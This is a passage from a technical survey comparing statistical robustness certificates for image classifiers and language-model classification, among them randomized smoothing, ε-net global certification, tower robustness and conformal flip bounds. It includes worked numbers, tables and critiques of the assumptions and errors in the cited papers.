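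The certified share is usually a little below the share that passed the grid, as it should be, but for scaling and brightness it is higher. If both figures describe the same 500 images, at least one image failed somewhere on the grid and was still certified to have a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰. This is possible if the failure is confined to a tiny part of the range, but it seems more likely that the bound is too low.

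### Randomized smoothing

CC-Cert does not change the classifier, but it has a small failure rate. Randomized smoothing (Cohen et al., 2019) removes the failure rate by replacing the classifier with its majority vote over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise.

A binomial bound comes first. If the top answer wins enough of the sampled votes, then with confidence 1 − α its true probability under noise is at least some number p_A above ½. The rest is geometry. Moving the input by a distance r moves the centre of the Gaussian cloud by r. For noise with standard deviation σ, the probability of the top answer can't fall below

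Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The worst case is a classifier whose decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the move. The top answer keeps its majority as long as this expression is above ½, so the prediction is constant at every distance below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

For example, if σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p_A is 0.993 and the certified radius is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all got the same answer, the radius would be 1.91.

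The guarantee holds even for a perturbation chosen by an attacker, but it covers only the voting classifier. Pautov and colleagues point out that this classifier is significantly slower than the original, because each prediction requires running the original many times. It also inherits the original's mistakes on noisy inputs. Gaussian noise can't be added to a word, so text needs another kind of noise and a different geometric argument.

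### Certifying the confident predictions all at once

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) certifies a whole population of inputs, whereas CC-Cert and smoothing certify one input at a time. It reduces each input to two numbers, the classifier's confidence in its prediction and the distance to the closest input with a different prediction. An input is a counterexample for a confidence level κ and a distance ρ if its confidence is at least κ and its distance is below ρ. The counterexamples fill a corner-shaped region on a graph of the two numbers.

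A sample is an ε-net if it contains at least one point from every such region that has a probability of ε or more. So if a region contains no point from an ε-net, its probability is below ε. A standard result from learning theory gives the sample size that produces an ε-net with high probability. That size depends on how complicated the regions are, not on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network.

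The procedure draws a sample, measures each input's confidence and distance, and finds the smallest distance, ρ, among the sampled inputs with confidence κ or more. If the share of all inputs with confidence κ or more is at least p_min, then the share of those inputs with a distance below ρ is less than ε/p_min. This holds simultaneously for every κ that meets the condition. Dividing by p_min turns a joint probability into a conditional one, as dividing by the share of near pairs did for the sensitivity.

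In their experiments, Blohm and colleagues used two settings, each with 99% confidence:

| How they measured the distance | ε | p_min | Limit on failures among confident inputs | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification tool | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 5% | 31,635 |
| Attack program | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 989,534 |

The samples are so large because the guarantee covers every κ and ρ at once. For one combination fixed in advance, testing about 2,100 or 53,000 inputs and finding no counterexamples would give the same ε.

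The choice of measuring method matters more than it appears from the table, because it determines what the certificate covers. The verification tool returns a distance within which the prediction cannot change. The attack program returns the distance to the closest input it found with a different prediction, and a closer one may exist. A certificate based on the attack program therefore bounds only how often that attack succeeds, and a better attack could succeed more often.

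Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks, then checked the guarantees on separate test images. In 211 runs, the test images were consistent with the guarantee at every confidence level. The worst violation was 1.7%, against a guaranteed 1%. Average running time ranged from about 12 seconds for the smallest network to about five hours for one with 9.5 million parameters.

The 19 violations may come from the sampling. Almost a million independent images weren't available, so the experiments added noise to a much smaller validation set. The paper includes a theorem for such substitutes. If the total variation distance between the sampled and the real population is Λ, the limit becomes

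(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

With the attack program's settings, a Λ of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 raises it above 100%. Noisy copies of validation images are surely farther than that from new photographs. The difference that matters is in confidence and distance, and it may be much smaller, but the test results are the only evidence for this in the experiments.

The ε-net argument also works for pairs of data points, with representation distance and loss change as the two numbers. With 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, it limits the joint failure rate to 5.3% for every radius and tolerance at which the sample contains no failures. Clopper–Pearson would give a limit of 0.3% for one such combination. So the average is more competitive when a user needs limits for all radii and tolerances. In the company's example, it gave 5.2% at a combination where ten pairs failed,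 and the ε-net argument gives no limit there.

### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim, who complained about guarantees with too many nested probabilities, propose a measure with only one. Draw a labelled input at random, then draw a random point from its neighbourhood. Tower robustness is the probability that the classifier gives this point the original input's label. (The name comes from the tower law, the rule that an average of averages is the overall average.)

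To bound it, they take each test input and ask whether at most a share κ of its neighbours are misclassified. An exact binomial test on random neighbours answers this, with a risk of error of at most α. At κ = 1% and α = 5%, an input needs at least 299 sampled neighbours to pass, and all 299 must be right. If P is the probability that a random input passes, their bounds on tower robustness are

lower: (1 − κ)(P − α) / (1 + α)

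upper: 1 − κ + κP / (1 − α).

For P = 0.9, these bounds are 80.1% and 99.9%. A sign error causes part of this wide gap. The derivation solves for the share of inputs that truly meet the threshold, and one term in the denominator should be negative. Correcting the sign changes 1 + α in the lower bound to 1 − α and raises the bound to 88.6%. The printed bound is still valid, but looser than necessary. Both versions treat P as known, although in practice it is a share of a finite test set and needs its own confidence bound.

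Tower robustness is a success rate, so one can get the same guarantee much more easily by drawing a single random neighbour for each of 1,000 test inputs and counting the mistakes. If there are 20, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is 2.9% with 95% confidence, so tower robustness is at least 97.1%. This method doesn't use κ, and it takes 1,000 runs of the classifier instead of at least 299,000.

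The per-input tests show how the errors are distributed, which the single count does not. A tower robustness of 97% could mean that every input has a few bad neighbours or that 3% of inputs have only bad neighbours.

### Margins for language models

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) certify individual prompts against harmless random changes, such as typos, invisible characters or a different layout. They study classification tasks in which the model's first generated token is the answer.

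The margin ρ is the distance from the prompt's internal representation to the nearest boundary where the correct answer would stop winning. A random change to the prompt shifts the margin by X, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the answer becomes wrong if X is −ρ or lower. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared deviation (X − μ)² gives Chebyshev's inequality, so if ρ + μ is positive,

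P(answer becomes wrong) ≤ σ² / (ρ + μ)².

Suppose ρ is 1, changes lower the margin by 0.2 on average, and σ is 0.3. The bound is 0.09/0.64, or 14%, which is too high for a certificate that allows 10%. Without the average shift, the bound would be 9% and the prompt would pass.

This is what Zhou and colleagues try to do. They estimate the systematic shift from sampled changes to the prompts and subtract it from the model's output, without retraining the model. The next table gives the average percentage of prompts for which the Chebyshev version certifies that at least 90% of random changes leave the answer correct:

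| Model | Layout changes, before | Layout changes, after | Text changes, before | Text changes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9 | 17.4 | 20.7 | 29.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9 | 36.4 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4 | 55.7 | 32.4 | 63.8 |

Accuracy on changed versions of certified prompts stayed at nearly 100% in tests, so the certificates seem cautious. The correction usually lowers accuracy on unchanged prompts. The method also requires access to the model's weights and, with more than two classes, the correct answers. The formula uses the true mean and variance, so replacing them with estimates from sampled changes adds an error that Chebyshev's inequality doesn't cover.

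The theorem in the paper's appendix uses Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities instead of Chebyshev's, but it is redundant at a failure rate of 10%. At that rate, it requires ρ + μ to exceed 2.15c, where c is the largest shift that any change in the considered range can cause. The mean shift μ can't exceed c, so the margin ρ must exceed 1.15c. But a margin above c already guarantees that no change in that range can make the answer wrong. Kalita and Singh describe the same problem in a flip bound that uses a Lipschitz constant. That bound equals 1 until the margin is so large that flips are impossible.

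### A conformal certificate for prediction flips

Kalita and Singh's own certificate does not require estimating a mean or variance. It applies to six mild changes to an image: a 2° rotation, a little more brightness, a little more contrast, faint noise, slight blurring and JPEG compression.

The classifier's raw output scores, before it converts them to probabilities, are called logits. Let γ be the gap between the two highest logits of the original image, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image changes. For the prediction to flip, some other class has to gain at least γ on the winner. So if the winner's logit changes by a and the other class's by b, in absolute value, then a + b ≥ γ. Since a + b is never more than √2 · √(a² + b²), a flip is possible only if

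γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length of Δ.

The certificate uses this inequality without having to alter the image it certifies:

1. Take 1,000 calibration images, which need no labels. For each one, apply all six changes and record R, the largest value of √2 · ‖Δ‖.
2. Sort the 1,000 values. For a failure level β of 5%, take the 951st smallest as the threshold.
3. Certify a new image if its γ is above the threshold.

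If a certified image flips, its R must be at least γ and therefore above the threshold. When the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values. The probability that it is above the 951st is therefore at most 50/1,001, just under 5%. This kind of argument is called conformal prediction.

They tested it in 84 runs, on 28 combinations of model and dataset with three random seeds each:

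| β | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | below 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

No run violated the guarantee, and most were far from the limit. For a flip, the image must have an unusually large R and a γ above the threshold, and the logits must move in the right direction.

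The guarantee can be misread in the same way as the joint bound on near pairs. It limits the share of *all* images that are both certified and flip, whereas a user holding a certified image wants to know how often certified images flip. At β = 5%, with 23.2% of images certified, the guarantee allows up to 0.05/0.232, or about 22%, of the certified images to flip. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the method certified only 1.2% of images at this level, so all of them could flip without violating the guarantee. The observed flip rates are far lower, but they are test results and not part of the certificate.

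As in the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, there is also no separate α, so the rate can be higher for an unlucky calibration set. The guarantee no longer holds if the new images come from a different source. When Kalita and Singh applied thresholds from clean images to corrupted ones, the method certified fewer than 1% of the corrupted images, and none of the certified images flipped.

### Comparing the certificates

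The methods differ mainly in what they draw at random, which determines the kind of failure rate they can limit.

| Method | What is random | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | the pair of data points | independent pairs, ratio with a known maximum | a limit on near failures among all pairs, for every tolerance and every radius from the floor up | loose bounds |
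| Counting near failures | the pair of data points | independent pairs, radius and tolerance fixed beforehand | a limit on failures among near pairs | a new count for each radius and tolerance |
| CC-Cert (Pautov and colleagues) | the transformation of one image | no rare, large changes in the output | a limit on flips for that image | 6,000 runs per image |
| Randomized smoothing | the noise on one input | Gaussian noise | no flips within a radius, for the voting classifier | many runs for every prediction |
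| ε-net (Blohm and colleagues) | the input | independent inputs, a reliable distance measurement | a limit on fragile inputs among confident ones | 31,635 or more distance measurements |
| Tower robustness (Mu and Lim) | the input and its neighbour | independent inputs, a stated distribution of neighbours | a lower limit on accuracy for random neighbours | at least 299 runs per passing input, or one with a plain count |
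| Language-model margins (Zhou and colleagues) | the change to one prompt | known mean and variance of the margin shift | a correct answer under at least 90% of changes | sampled changes for each prompt, access to weights |
| Conformal certificate (Kalita and Singh) | the calibration set, the new image and the noise | new images from the same source | a limit on images that are certified and flip | seven runs per calibration image, then one per new image |
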